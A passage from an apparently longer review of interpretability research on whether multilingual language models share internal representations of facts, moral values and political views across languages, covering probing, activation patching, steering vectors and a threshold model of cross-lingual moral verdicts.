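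When Qian and Scherrer patched Gemma with a whole donor state or the mean difference, 76–97% of its outputs were in English. When they used sparse autoencoder features that they had checked by hand, no more than 5% were, the same as without a patch. A signal can evidently control the output without corresponding to any small set of features, so diagrams built from features may leave out something important.

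### Language is readable in every layer

*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) found that the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model, indicate which language it is reading even in the middle layers, which people often describe as language-neutral. Martins and Dunn took 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the hidden states within each sentence. They then averaged over all the sentences in each language to get a centre for that language at every layer. At the first, middle and last layers, 98–99% of sentences were closest to the centre of their own language. A classifier trained on the states could also distinguish about 200 languages almost equally well at every layer, scoring between 0.88 and 0.91 out of 1.

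Martins and Dunn also used sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Placing a clearly Spanish or Portuguese sentence in front changed the model's states for the same words. A Portuguese sentence had the larger effect, which they interpret as a sign that the model leans towards Spanish when the context doesn't indicate the language.

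All this is compatible with the sum z_C + z_ℓ that Dumas and colleagues proposed. Every sentence in the parliamentary test appears in all three languages, so averaging over them gives the same content part each time:

centre of language ℓ = average of z_C + z_ℓ

The centres then differ only in the language part, and a sentence will be closest to its own language's centre even if the rest of its state is completely neutral. The test can detect z_ℓ but can't show whether z_C is shared. Martins and Dunn say their results don't rule out language-neutral concepts.

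The finding matters for explanation C, in which the model represents the case the same way in every language but weighs it separately in each. If the middle layers had lost all trace of the language, the model could not treat a Hindi case differently from an English one until it began to choose words. Because the language can still be read from those layers, later layers could use the same facts about the parent and the diary but weigh privacy differently in each language. Martins and Dunn did not test whether Llama uses the information this way, and they studied only one small model.

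### Similar states in models that share nothing

Much of the evidence for a shared space is that translations activate the same features or have states that point in similar directions. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, show how far such similarities can arise without shared processing. They compared models that had each learned a single language, with separate vocabularies, parameters and training texts. The non-English texts contained at most 0.1% English.

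The researchers measured how similarly two models arrange the same sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled so that they no longer matched. The patterns were more alike for related languages and with more training text.

The numbers themselves were not interchangeable, since each model had its own coordinates. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for a rotation W that would turn one model's states into the other's:

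minimise ‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I

X contains one model's states for a set of sentences, and Y contains the other model's states for their translations. A rotation (or reflection) preserves all distances and angles, so it can't create a similarity between the two sets of states that wasn't already there. After rotation, the nearest state in the other model belonged to the correct translation for 88.7% of new sentences, compared with 0.2% without rotation.

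Zhou and colleagues then patched between models. While a German model completed a sentence like "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" ("The capital of France is"), they inserted an English model's rotated state for a different country. This made the other country's capital more probable in 85% of cases. Across the five target languages tested, the figure ranged from 66% to 85%, compared with 76–98% for patches within a single model and about 50% for random states. They counted any increase in the other capital's probability, even a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% that left the model answering "Paris". Their description of the German result as flipping the prediction is therefore stronger than the measure supports.

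Even so, the English and German models can't share a process, because they have no parts in common. Their states resemble each other because both learned from text about the same world. If both condemned the parent for reading the diary, they would be making two judgments, and retraining the English model would leave the German one unchanged. Similar states inside one multilingual model could arise the same way, so on their own they aren't evidence against explanation D.

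Patching within a single model is stronger evidence. Dumas and colleagues moved states from German prompts into French ones without rotating them, whereas unrotated patches between the separate models did worse than random ones. Training one model on many languages evidently gives those languages common coordinates, so the part of the model that writes Chinese can use a state that came from German. But two processes could share coordinates and still be separate, as the processes behind the English and Chinese answers in Xiang and colleagues' unlearning experiment may have been.

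## Whether moral and political values are represented once for all languages

Most languages have a close equivalent of "book", and anyone with a dictionary can check whether a model has produced it. Loyalty is harder to study because researchers first have to choose sentences that represent it, and Chinese and English speakers may choose different ones.

*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad attempt to test whether models represent values once for all languages. It covers 16 languages and seven concepts: commonsense morality, deontology (duty-based ethics), utilitarianism (judging acts by their effect on well-being), fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. The tests used the Llama 2 family; Qwen, trained mainly on Chinese and English; and BLOOMZ, trained on a more even mix of languages.

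For each concept, they collected pairs of opposite texts. One harmfulness pair was a request for a tutorial on making breakfast and a request for one on making a bomb. They made each concept's vector v by subtraction, as for steering, and then tested it on new pairs. They counted a pair as recognised when v·r⁺ was greater than v·r⁻, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the hidden states at the end of the two texts. Guessing would succeed half the time. Even the smallest BLOOMZ model recognised at least about 65% of pairs in every language in its training text, and the largest recognised more than 81% in ten of its twelve languages.

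Vectors for the same concept in different languages were most alike in the middle layers, but the degree of similarity depended on the training mix. In Llama 2 7B, the English vectors stood apart from those of the other languages, which were more alike. In BLOOMZ, the outliers were the four languages with the least training text: Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa.

Xu, Dong and colleagues also tested vectors from one language on another. They counted a transfer as successful if the vector did at least as well as the second language's own. In Llama 2 and Qwen, successful transfers mostly went from languages with more training text to languages with less. This may partly be an effect of the measure, because a language that the model has learned poorly will have a poor vector of its own, which is easy to match. The researchers recognise this problem but report that accuracy within each language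 doesn't fully determine the pattern.

A more serious limitation is that all the non-English texts were English examples translated with Google Translate. A vector that tracked dangerous objects instead of harm would also transfer between languages, because the examples include a bomb and the models represent that word similarly in many languages. The study shows that models recognise the same examples in translation, but it can't show whether they represent Chinese and English writers' ideas of fairness in the same way.

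### Virtue and vice in English and Chinese

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, began with a separate moral dictionary for each language. Both dictionaries follow Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (purity and the sacred). Each foundation has a virtue and a vice, which gives ten categories. The experiment on Llama 3.1 had four steps:

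1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote sentences around the dictionary words. Each pair has a neutral opening, a virtuous ending and a vicious one, with similar length and grammar. At an animal shelter, for instance, the narrator either shows compassion by volunteering or shows apathy by ignoring the animals.
2. The researchers ran the sentences through Llama and recorded the hidden state at the last token.
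3. In each language, they trained ten yes-or-no probes, each of which had to distinguish one category from the other nine.
4. They tested each probe on sentences in the other language.

They then compared the two directions of transfer:

δ = accuracy(English → Chinese) − accuracy(Chinese → English)

The arrow points from the training language to the test language. A negative δ means that the Chinese probe did better on English than the English probe did on Chinese. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the Chinese concept is broader, since a probe for a broad concept should recognise a narrow version of it but not the reverse. The largest gaps were these:

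| Category | Gap δ | Cultural explanation offered by Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Care | About −0.28 | The Confucian idea of 仁 (benevolence) covers more than avoiding harm |
| Betrayal | About −0.29 | Chinese loyalty includes duties to the family and the group |
| Sanctity as a virtue | About +0.30 | English training text covers a wide range of religious ideas |
| Authority as a virtue | About +0.22 | English has a general idea of rank, while the Chinese one is tied to particular hierarchies |

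The gap was below 0.06 in four other categories. Probes for degradation, the vice opposed to sanctity, transferred well in both directions, while probes for unfairness, loyalty as a virtue and defiance of authority transferred poorly in both. A gap near zero can therefore mean either that two languages share a category or that they share very little.

The cultural explanations are plausible, but several others could also produce these gaps. The simplest is the amount of data, since there were 11,014 Chinese samples and 4,208 English ones. More training examples usually make a better probe, which would push δ below zero. This could contribute to the results for care and betrayal, but it can't explain why sanctity and authority went the other way.

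The two dictionaries also put different things under the same label. The Chinese loyalty category includes an official who refuses bribes (清风两袖, "incorruptible"), whom an English speaker would more naturally call fair or honest. One Chinese example of sanctity is about using elegant language at a solemn meeting, while an English one describes an ancient temple that people have left untouched. These differences may well be cultural, but they could make probes transfer badly between the languages even if Llama represented every concept identically in both.

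Some sentences don't fit their labels either, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did no large-scale human check. In one English example of betrayal, the narrator criticises an "infidel" for undermining the group's goals, which sounds more like loyalty. In a Chinese example, the narrator calls himself a 国蠹 ("national pest") who plunders resources for personal gain. Each sentence had to contain its dictionary word, so a probe could do well by detecting that kind of word without detecting who did what.

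Uneven accuracy could also explain the gaps. A separate probe that chose among all ten categories peaked at 65.6% in English and about 63% in Chinese, compared with 10% for guessing in either language. An average difference of under three points is too small to explain gaps of 22 to 30 points, but single categories may differ more. The formula for δ also compares scores on two different test sets. Suppose the English care probe scores 70% on Chinese sentences and the Chinese probe scores 98% on English ones, so δ is −0.28. If the Chinese probe scores only 71% on Chinese sentences, the English probe has lost almost nothing by changing language, and δ is negative because the Chinese sentences are harder to classify.

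A probe can also fail in a new language because its threshold is wrong. Suppose that a hidden state is the sum of a content part z_C and a language part, as Dumas and colleagues proposed. When a probe with direction w and constant b moves from English to Chinese, its score for the same content becomes

w·(z_C + z_Chinese) + b = [w·(z_C + z_English) + b] + w·(z_Chinese − z_English)

The last term is the same for every sentence and has nothing to do with morality. If it is large, even a probe that points in exactly the right direction will put nearly all the Chinese sentences in one class. This could explain why some categories transferred poorly both ways. It could also produce a gap if the examples lie further apart in one language than in the other. The test Xu, Dong and colleagues used avoids the problem because it compares two texts in the same language, so the term cancels out.

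Probes might also transfer between languages because they detect only whether a sentence is pleasant or unpleasant. A care probe that did this would correctly label every example of care and reject the five vices, but it would mislabel the other four virtues as care. If half the test sentences were examples of care and the rest came evenly from the other nine categories, the probe would be right 78% of the time (½ + ½ × 5/9). Accuracy well above 50% is therefore not enough to show that English and Chinese share a concept of care. The experiment supports some overlap between the two languages, at least in what Llama treats as good and bad, but it is weak evidence for differences between Confucian and Western morality inside the model.

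### Moving values with vectors from another language

Steering can change how a model answers questions about moral values. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used short moral scenarios to make a vector for each of the five moral foundations in 14 models. They added each vector while the model answered a standard questionnaire about the foundations. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers changed almost in proportion to the vector's strength, and they moved the other way when the researchers reversed the vector.

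These results come from the layer that responded best in each case, so they show what steering can achieve in favourable conditions. The vectors were also not very specific, since they shifted answers about other values and about political ideology. The shifts followed a link that psychologists have found in people between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, took such vectors across languages. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes security, tradition and benevolence. From 26,334 questions that people had put to chatbots, they generated English replies and contrasted those that expressed a given value with those that did not. They made one set of vectors from ordinary replies and another from replies in which they had told the model to hold the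 value. They then steered Qwen2.5 7B with these English vectors while it filled in Schwartz's questionnaire in five languages. The average rise on its six-point scale was:

| Source of the English vector | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
| Replies told to hold the value | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 |

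Han and colleagues describe the loss across languages as moderate. The vectors from ordinary replies lost no effect in Spanish and French, but had 26% less effect in Chinese and 31% less in Korean. The languages differed less when the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10. Those scores rose by between 0.85 in Chinese and 1.06 in French. Testing vectors made from Chinese and Korean replies would show whether the English ones fit those languages less well or whether Qwen is simply harder to steer in them. The size of the effect also depends on the starting score, because a model that already scores high on a value has little room to rise.

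Transfer also works from Chinese. Xu, Xu and colleagues (*Same Values, Different Languages?*, 2026) built dilemmas around twelve Chinese social values, such as patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They took topics from the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, and had a DeepSeek model write dilemmas with two options, one that upheld the value and one that sacrificed it for short-term or personal gain. Reviewers kept 14,400 dilemmas, which the team translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. Vectors from the Chinese versions increased agreement with the value-upholding options in all five other languages.

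Xu, Xu and colleagues infer only that the languages partly share their representations of these values. That caution is justified, because the unsteered answers differed between languages, especially in Mistral 7B, whose agreement score was 28% lower in Chinese than in English (63.6 against 88.1). A common vector can shift answers in the same direction in every language even if the unsteered answers differ.

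It is also unclear how specifically Chinese the transferred values are. The vector may encode unselfishness in general, since the rejected option often favours personal gain. Or it might make the models more willing to agree with anything, which would raise the same score. One could test this last possibility by measuring whether the vector also increases agreement with the selfish options.

### Steering political answers

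Debevc and colleagues argue from the models' behaviour that they don't represent political views separately for each language. Steering offers a way to look for a shared representation inside the model. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, first measured how much unsteered answers differed between languages. They gave the Political Compass questionnaire to seven models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions in each language as a baseline. Every model's answers differed significantly by language. In Aya Expanse 32B, 53 of the 91 language pairs differed on the social axis and 44 on the economic axis.

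They then made political steering vectors from English text and applied them unchanged in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The vectors shifted the answers in all four languages, even though the same model gave different answers in different languages. The result for Mistral and the Chinese values was similar.

Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, doubt that political directions are already comparable across languages. Their evaluation covers 33 languages. Their steering method rotates each language's hidden states to match the English ones, then applies a common vector that should make the answers more neutral. They report more even results than with separate vectors for each language, particularly in Asian languages.

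If a rotation were needed, that would count against a single ready-made political representation, but this comparison doesn't show that one is needed. Showing that would require comparing the rotated vector with an unrotated English one, which is closer to what Gurgurov and colleagues used with some success. Success after a rotation also doesn't show that the languages share a process, because Zhou and colleagues aligned separately trained English and German models in the same way, and those models had no parts in common.

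Nadeem and colleagues' steering results are also weak evidence that the languages share an axis from left to right. They score answers from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian). Steering moved the average from −2.49 to −0.78 in Portuguese, from −1.10 to −0.37 in English and from +2.62 to +0.90 in Zulu. In all 32 languages for which they give figures, the score kept its sign and shrank to between 31% and 44% of its original size. A push to the left would have made the negative scores more negative. The vector seems to have made both left- and right-leaning answers milder, which is useful if the aim is neutrality. Vaguer answers would also have scored closer to zero, because the scoring method multiplies a fixed value for each answer by a classifier's confidence in it.

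### Having a concept and reaching a verdict

A model can represent loyalty without judging a particular act disloyal, and it can classify an act as disloyal without judging it wrong. Hu and colleagues give the example of a son who kills the scammer who stole an elderly woman's life savings. They suggest that the model may represent the killing both as loyalty to family and as harm to another person. Both descriptions would be accurate, but they do not settle whether the son was right. Representing privacy and parental care likewise does not settle the diary question.

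Much of the steering evidence concerns concepts in this sense. When Hu and colleagues added their care vector to Llama, the share of virtuous continuations rose from 65% to 92%. In one story, for example, a girl picked up an injured bird to help it. The model wrote about kinder people, but it didn't judge anyone. Questionnaires come closer to judgment because they ask which principles matter. But endorsing loyalty in general doesn't determine what it requires in a given case.

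Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked at what happens when values conflict. One of the 300 dilemmas is about a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair of values, such as care and authority, a probe learned to distinguish the dilemmas from neutral sentences. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much of the probe's direction w came from the directions for the two values involved:

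S = ‖projection of w onto the plane spanned by w_care and w_authority‖²

With w scaled to length 1, S is 1 if the dilemma is only a mixture of its two values and 0 if it has nothing in common with them. The overlap was 2.7 times as large with the dilemma's own values as with mismatched ones, but most of the direction was specific to the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment".

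The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The probes compared dilemmas with neutral sentences, not acts the model judged right with acts it judged wrong, so they could have missed a verdict present in the same hidden states. The models were also small and had not been trained to answer questions, so they may have been less likely to form a verdict.

The formula that Li, Kang and De Bie fitted to moral verdicts makes the distinction more precise. A probe for care or loyalty is evidence about s_d, the strength of a consideration, but not about its weight β_d. If steering increases s_d by an amount α, the log-odds of the verdict in language ℓ change by

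α × β_d(ℓ)

A vector that pushes English and Korean answers the same way therefore shows that the weight has the same sign in both languages. The weights can still differ in size, which could reverse the verdict in a close case. Steering should work across languages if the model makes a single judgment (explanations A and B), but also if it shares only the description of the case and weighs it separately in each language (explanation C). Successful steering is harder to explain if processing is fully separate (explanation D), though separate processes that use the same coordinates might respond to the same vector.

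Another limit of steering is that it shows that later layers respond to the added vector, not that the model uses that direction without steering. Han and colleagues, for example, took the vectors from replies the model gave when told to hold a value and removed the part they shared with the vectors from its ordinary replies. In Korean, what remained raised the scores by 1.96 points, as much as the complete vectors did. The model's Korean answers thus responded strongly to directions at right angles to those that mark the same values in its ordinary English replies.

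Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model relies on it. If v has length 1, the intervention is

h ← h − (h·v)v

Suppose we made a privacy vector from English text and removed it while the model judged, in Chinese, the parent who read the diary. If this made the model more lenient towards the parent, and removing unrelated directions did not, the Chinese verdict would depend on something the model also represents in English. Most work on moral steering has not tested this. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses English scenarios and leaves even the transfer of its steering vectors to other languages for future work.

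## Why shared representations still produce different answers

A model can respond to the same steering vector in several languages and still answer differently depending on the language, as Mistral 7B did on Chinese social values. This can happen because the languages share only part of the computation. The model turns a question into shared states, works out an answer from them, and puts that answer into words, and processing can differ between languages at any of these steps. Most of the evidence comes from questions with a correct answer, where faults are easy to recognise.

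### Questions that never reach the shared states

If a model processes Thai poorly, its hidden states for a Thai question may never resemble those for the English version. It then can't use what it learned from English text, even if it uses the same later layers for both languages.

Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, looked for this problem in 24 languages besides English. They used multiple-choice tests of reading comprehension, common sense and story endings. For each language, they separated the questions a model answered correctly in both that language and English from those it answered correctly only in English. They then checked how well the two versions of each question aligned. One of their illustrations has the premise "I am a cat" and the endings "Meow" and "Woof", in English and French. If e_i is the English state for the premise with ending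 i, and f_i is the French one, the question counts as aligned when

S(e_i, f_i) > S(e_i, f_j) for every i ≠ j

where S is cosine similarity. The English cat that meows must be closer to the French cat that meows than to the French cat that barks.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the representations of questions answered correctly in both languages were better aligned in 30 of 33 comparisons, though only eight of those differences were statistically significant. Ravisankar and colleagues then applied activation patching to 148 reading questions that Llama answered correctly in English but wrongly in Italian. They copied the model's internal state from the English run into the Italian run at the second-to-last position of the prompt. At layer 14 of 32, this corrected 68.9% of the answers.

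The options were labelled A to D in both languages, so the English state might simply have contained the correct letter. To test this, the researchers patched in states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. States from the matching English question corrected 41.2 percentage points more answers, so about three-fifths of their corrections depended on the content of the question.

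That still doesn't prove Llama misread the Italian, because the patched state may already have contained the substance of the answer, as in Qian and Scherrer's experiments. The alignment scores are more direct evidence about reading, but they are only correlations.

Llama also answered some questions correctly only in Italian. It answered 723 of the 900 questions correctly in English and 624 in Italian. It got 148 of the 723 wrong in Italian, so it must have answered 49 correctly in Italian but not in English. Ravisankar and colleagues did not patch from Italian into English, and they warn that forcing other languages to align with English could erase local knowledge.

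Names seem to cause much of the difficulty with factual questions. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave consistent answers mostly when they could translate the names of the things involved. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving names in their original language while translating the rest of the question recovered 60–70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models otherwise lost. The diary question contains no names, but a model could still miss the secrecy in 偷看 ("read secretly").

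### Working in the language of the question

A model may understand a question and then work on it separately in each language. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn studied this possibility in three sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the answer options in the question's own language with those of their English translations:

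log [p(options in the question's language) / p(options in English)]

A positive value means that the hidden state favours the question's own language. The middle layers of the two smaller Gemma models favoured English, while the 27-billion-parameter version began to favour the question's own language at layer 22. In the languages with the highest ratios, a model's answers also tended to be the least accurate and the least consistent with its answers in other languages.

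Lim, Aji and Cohn report that this drawback is smaller in larger models, which may be better at storing and retrieving knowledge separately in each language. However, the effect of size depends on the test. Among Qwen models, the correlation between the ratio and consistency weakened from −0.4 in the smallest to zero in the largest on reading comprehension, but it was −0.9 at every size on a test of completing everyday descriptions.

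The correlation may also partly reflect tokenization. The researchers averaged the probabilities over an option's tokens, and the later tokens of a word are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. This could inflate the ratios for languages whose words split into many tokens, which are often the languages that models handle worst.

Their steering experiment avoids this problem. They took 50 questions in English and another language, averaged the difference between the hidden states, and added the result while the model answered new questions in the other language. In the smallest Gemma model, pushing towards English made answers more accurate and more consistent with the English ones, and pushing the other way made them less so. Steering helped larger models less. In the largest Qwen model, it sometimes made answers more consistent but less accurate, perhaps because the push towards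 English made useful knowledge in other languages harder to reach.

### Losing the answer in the last layers

When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 7B answers "多伦多" ("Toronto"), although the logit lens shows "Ottawa" in its middle layers. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) traced many conflicts of this kind to the step where the model converts the shared concept into the language of the answer. They used 2,619 facts to test Llama 2 in 12 languages and BLOOM 560M, a small model with a more balanced training mix, in seven.

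Right and wrong answers began in much the same way. In Llama 2, the correct answer rose in the rankings from about layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. The model began switching to the language of the question around layer 28, and when it failed, a wrong word then moved above the right one. BLOOM began this switch at about layer 19.

To test whether the last layers were responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced them with a simple approximation,

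h_N ≈ W h_n + b

where h_n is the state at a late layer n and h_N is the final state. They fitted W and b for each language on facts that the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM.

These gains remove only about 16% of Llama's wrong answers and 15% of BLOOM's. The method could have missed some late errors, because in Llama it started at layer 30, after the switch had begun, and because a linear formula only approximates what the layers do. Still, many of the remaining errors could arise earlier.

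Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, counted both kinds of failure in Llama 3.2 3B, using the same facts in several languages. For 21.7% of the model's wrong answers, the correct English answer had appeared in the middle layers and was then lost. For the other 78.3%, it had never ranked first. A steering vector taken from translation tasks reduced the first kind of failure, raising the share of correct English intermediate answers that became correct final answers from 39.6% to 67.7% across the languages tested.

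Many of the other failures seem to begin before the model retrieves an answer, and may be failures to understand the question. To complete "The main religion in Thailand is", for example, the model has to identify religion as the topic. At layer 16, the lens ranked the English word for the topic first in 43.3% of English prompts, but in only 32.7% of prompts in other languages.

### Why similar states are not enough

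*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) compared the similarity of hidden states with the consistency of answers, layer by layer. The study took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced only the subject with its name in another language, such as Arabic or Tamil. A consistent model should predict the same next word either way.

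Similarity and consistency followed different patterns. In the larger of two Llama models, similarity rose until the middle layers. Consistency recovered from there but hit a bottleneck in the last layer. Larger models in general were only slightly more consistent. Ai and colleagues conclude that similar states may be necessary for consistent answers but are not sufficient.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the states for an English and a Chinese question are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the model answers "yes" when the second number is positive. The cosine similarity of the two states is

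(10 × 10 + 1 × (−1)) / (10² + 1²) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

They are almost identical by this measure, but the answers are opposite. The first number could represent everything the two versions share, such as the parent, the daughter and the diary, and the second could represent which way the model leans on a close question.

The claim that matching answers require similar states applies less well to verdicts. Two unrelated processes will rarely output the same obscure town by chance, but they can easily both output "wrong". Labat and colleagues found that models with no hidden states in common agreed on several questions about values.

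### How far these accounts conflict

| Study | Models | Form of the answer | Where the languages mainly diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravisankar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | A letter | By the middle layers |
| Lim, Aji and Cohn | Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, from 2 to 32 billion parameters | A letter | In the middle layers, especially in larger models |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and BLOOM 560M | A word in the question's language | In the last layers |
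| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | A word in the question's language | Usually before a correct English answer appears |
| Ai and colleagues | Several families, including Llama 3 | An English word | In the last layer of the larger Llama model |

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. A model that answers with a letter has nothing to translate at the end, so the first two studies could hardly have found the failure that Wang and colleagues describe. A question about Canada's capital requires far less reading than a comprehension passage, so the model has fewer chances to fail early.

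Wang and colleagues found mostly late errors and Lu and colleagues mostly earlier ones, possibly because they chose different errors to study. The task can't explain the difference, since both asked for simple facts. Wang and colleagues studied errors on facts that a model got right in English, whereas Lu and colleagues counted all wrong answers, which may include facts the model did not know in any language. Wang and colleagues also averaged the right answer's ranking over many errors, and that average can improve even if the right answer never comes first in many of them.

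The bottleneck that Ai and colleagues found in the last layer needs a different explanation, because their sentences were in English apart from the subject, so the model did not have to translate its answer. The foreign name may have caused the model to start switching languages even though the sentence didn't require it.

Lim, Aji and Cohn measured something different from Lindsey and colleagues, which may explain why their results on model size seem to conflict. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does. But an internal state can favour Chinese words over English ones and still share most of its features with the English version, so larger models may both share more content and rely less on English. The models also came from different developers, so size may not explain the difference at all.

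Some conflicts may not involve any lasting difference between languages. Piratla and colleagues argue that a model often prefers the same answer in both languages but is less sure of it in one. In their formulation, the scores for the possible answers keep their order and shrink:

z_target = γ z_source, with 0 < γ ≤ 1

A model's sampled answers vary more when its scores for the possible answers are closer together. Researchers tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking each question ten times in each language. They compared answers in the source language, in which the fact was originally written down, with answers in other languages. After they pooled the answers, about 90% of the questions in one test and 95% in the other showed no clear difference between the source language and the others. Agreement was also higher when the model was more confident in the source language.

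This affects how researchers should interpret answers given with randomness turned off. When asked what year the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti began (the answer is 1992), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave answers that averaged 1991.7 with a spread of about eight years when randomness was on. With randomness off, it answered 1986 every time. A researcher who saw only the 1986 answers would think the model was firmly mistaken rather than uncertain.

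Better models may still give conflicting answers in different languages. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) observes that as models have improved, inconsistency has moved to harder tasks rather than disappeared. It also finds that answers vary more from run to run in languages with less training text.

### One scale of severity, two cut-offs

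A verdict such as "wrong" is easy to translate, so losing the answer in the last layers should matter less for verdicts than for the names of capitals. But unlike factual answers, verdicts can also conflict because the model is stricter in one language, even when it understands the case the same way in both.

Suppose it gives every case a severity score s, which is the same in all languages, and answers "wrong" when s is above a cut-off c that depends on the language. The cut-off is 0.50 in English and 0.60 in Chinese:

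| Dilemma | Severity in both languages | English verdict | Chinese verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent reads a postcard left on the kitchen table | 0.30 | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| A parent reads the diary out of fear for the daughter | 0.55 | Wrong | Not wrong |
| A parent reads the diary aloud to guests | 0.80 | Wrong | Wrong |

The ranking of the cases is identical, yet the model gives different verdicts on the diary. Only cases with scores between 0.50 and 0.60 can change verdict. If the scores in a test are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 10% of the cases fall in that range and cross-lingual agreement is 90%. If half the cases fall in that range, agreement drops to 50% for the same model. A collection of hard dilemmas will therefore make a model look much less consistent than a collection of easy ones.

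Real models also have some randomness. One way to include it is

P(wrong) = σ((s − c)/τ)

where σ, as in a probe, keeps the result between 0 and 1, and τ sets how gradually the verdict changes around the cut-off. With τ = 0.05, the probability of "wrong" for the frightened parent is 73% in English and 27% in Chinese. One answer in each language will conflict 61% of the time. For each of the other two dilemmas, the figure is about 2%, so the middle case produces some 94% of all the expected conflicts.

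Two English answers about the frightened parent would also conflict 39% of the time. In borderline cases, a different cut-off, different wording or chance can flip the verdict. These cases therefore account for most disagreement, and a flipped verdict is little evidence of what caused the flip.

Repeating the question can help distinguish a changed cut-off from uncertainty. If the two languages have the same cut-off but one has a larger τ, taking the majority verdict in each language will bring the verdicts together, as pooling did for the factual questions in Piratla and colleagues' study. If the cut-offs differ, majority voting will make the verdicts conflict more often. With enough repetitions, the majority verdict on the frightened parent will almost always be "wrong" in English and "not wrong" in Chinese.

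Psychologists have long separated these two things in human judgment. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies their method, signal detection theory, to models that must decide when to act. If H is how often a model acts when it should and F is how often it acts when it shouldn't, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart, and the criterion c measures how reluctant it is to act. These formulas require known right answers, which moral dilemmas often lack. But the paper also uses a version that plots how often a model says yes against a score for each question. With severity ratings from people as the score, researchers could fit such a curve to the verdicts in each language. A curve that shifts sideways would indicate a different cut-off,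 and a flatter one would indicate more uncertainty.

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, by Li, Kang and De Bie, fits a formula in which the weighted sum of considerations corresponds to severity and −β₀ to the cut-off. They found that the models' moral priorities stayed stable while how harshly the models judged overall shifted, as the threshold model predicts. They also found that dilemmas whose judgments flipped when the input language changed tended to flip when the reasoning language changed, which would make sense if both changes mainly affect borderline cases.

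Studies within a single language also suggest that verdicts change more easily on borderline cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum and nearly 30,000 altered versions of them. An alteration was more likely to change a model's verdict if its verdict on the original varied more between repeated runs. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) moved the cut-off by giving four models a more lenient standard for judging whether something was unsafe. Verdicts changed 3 to 20 percentage points more often on ambiguous items than on clear ones, and almost every change was from unsafe to safe. But verdicts also changed on 30% to 68% of the clear items, so either the new standard was much more lenient or many of these items were less clear than their label suggests.

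A common severity score won't explain every conflict. Farid and colleagues describe a case where a model judged, in five languages, a trainer's excuse for stopping a training session. It accepted the excuse in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, and rejected it in Arabic. In English and Chinese, it explained that the trainer's overwork and need for rest justified stopping. In Arabic, it explained that the trainer's inability to continue made the excuse invalid. If these explanations reflect how the model reached its verdicts, it counted the same fact in favor of the excuse in English and Chinese and against it in Arabic. Applying different cut-offs to a shared severity score could not produce that reversal.

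*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) found that the ranking of the models doing the judging changed with the language of the prompt. In seven of 15 pairs, the order differed significantly between languages. This result is also consistent with the threshold model. If one model becomes stricter in Arabic and another in Hindi, their order can change even though each ranks the cases it judges the same way in every language.

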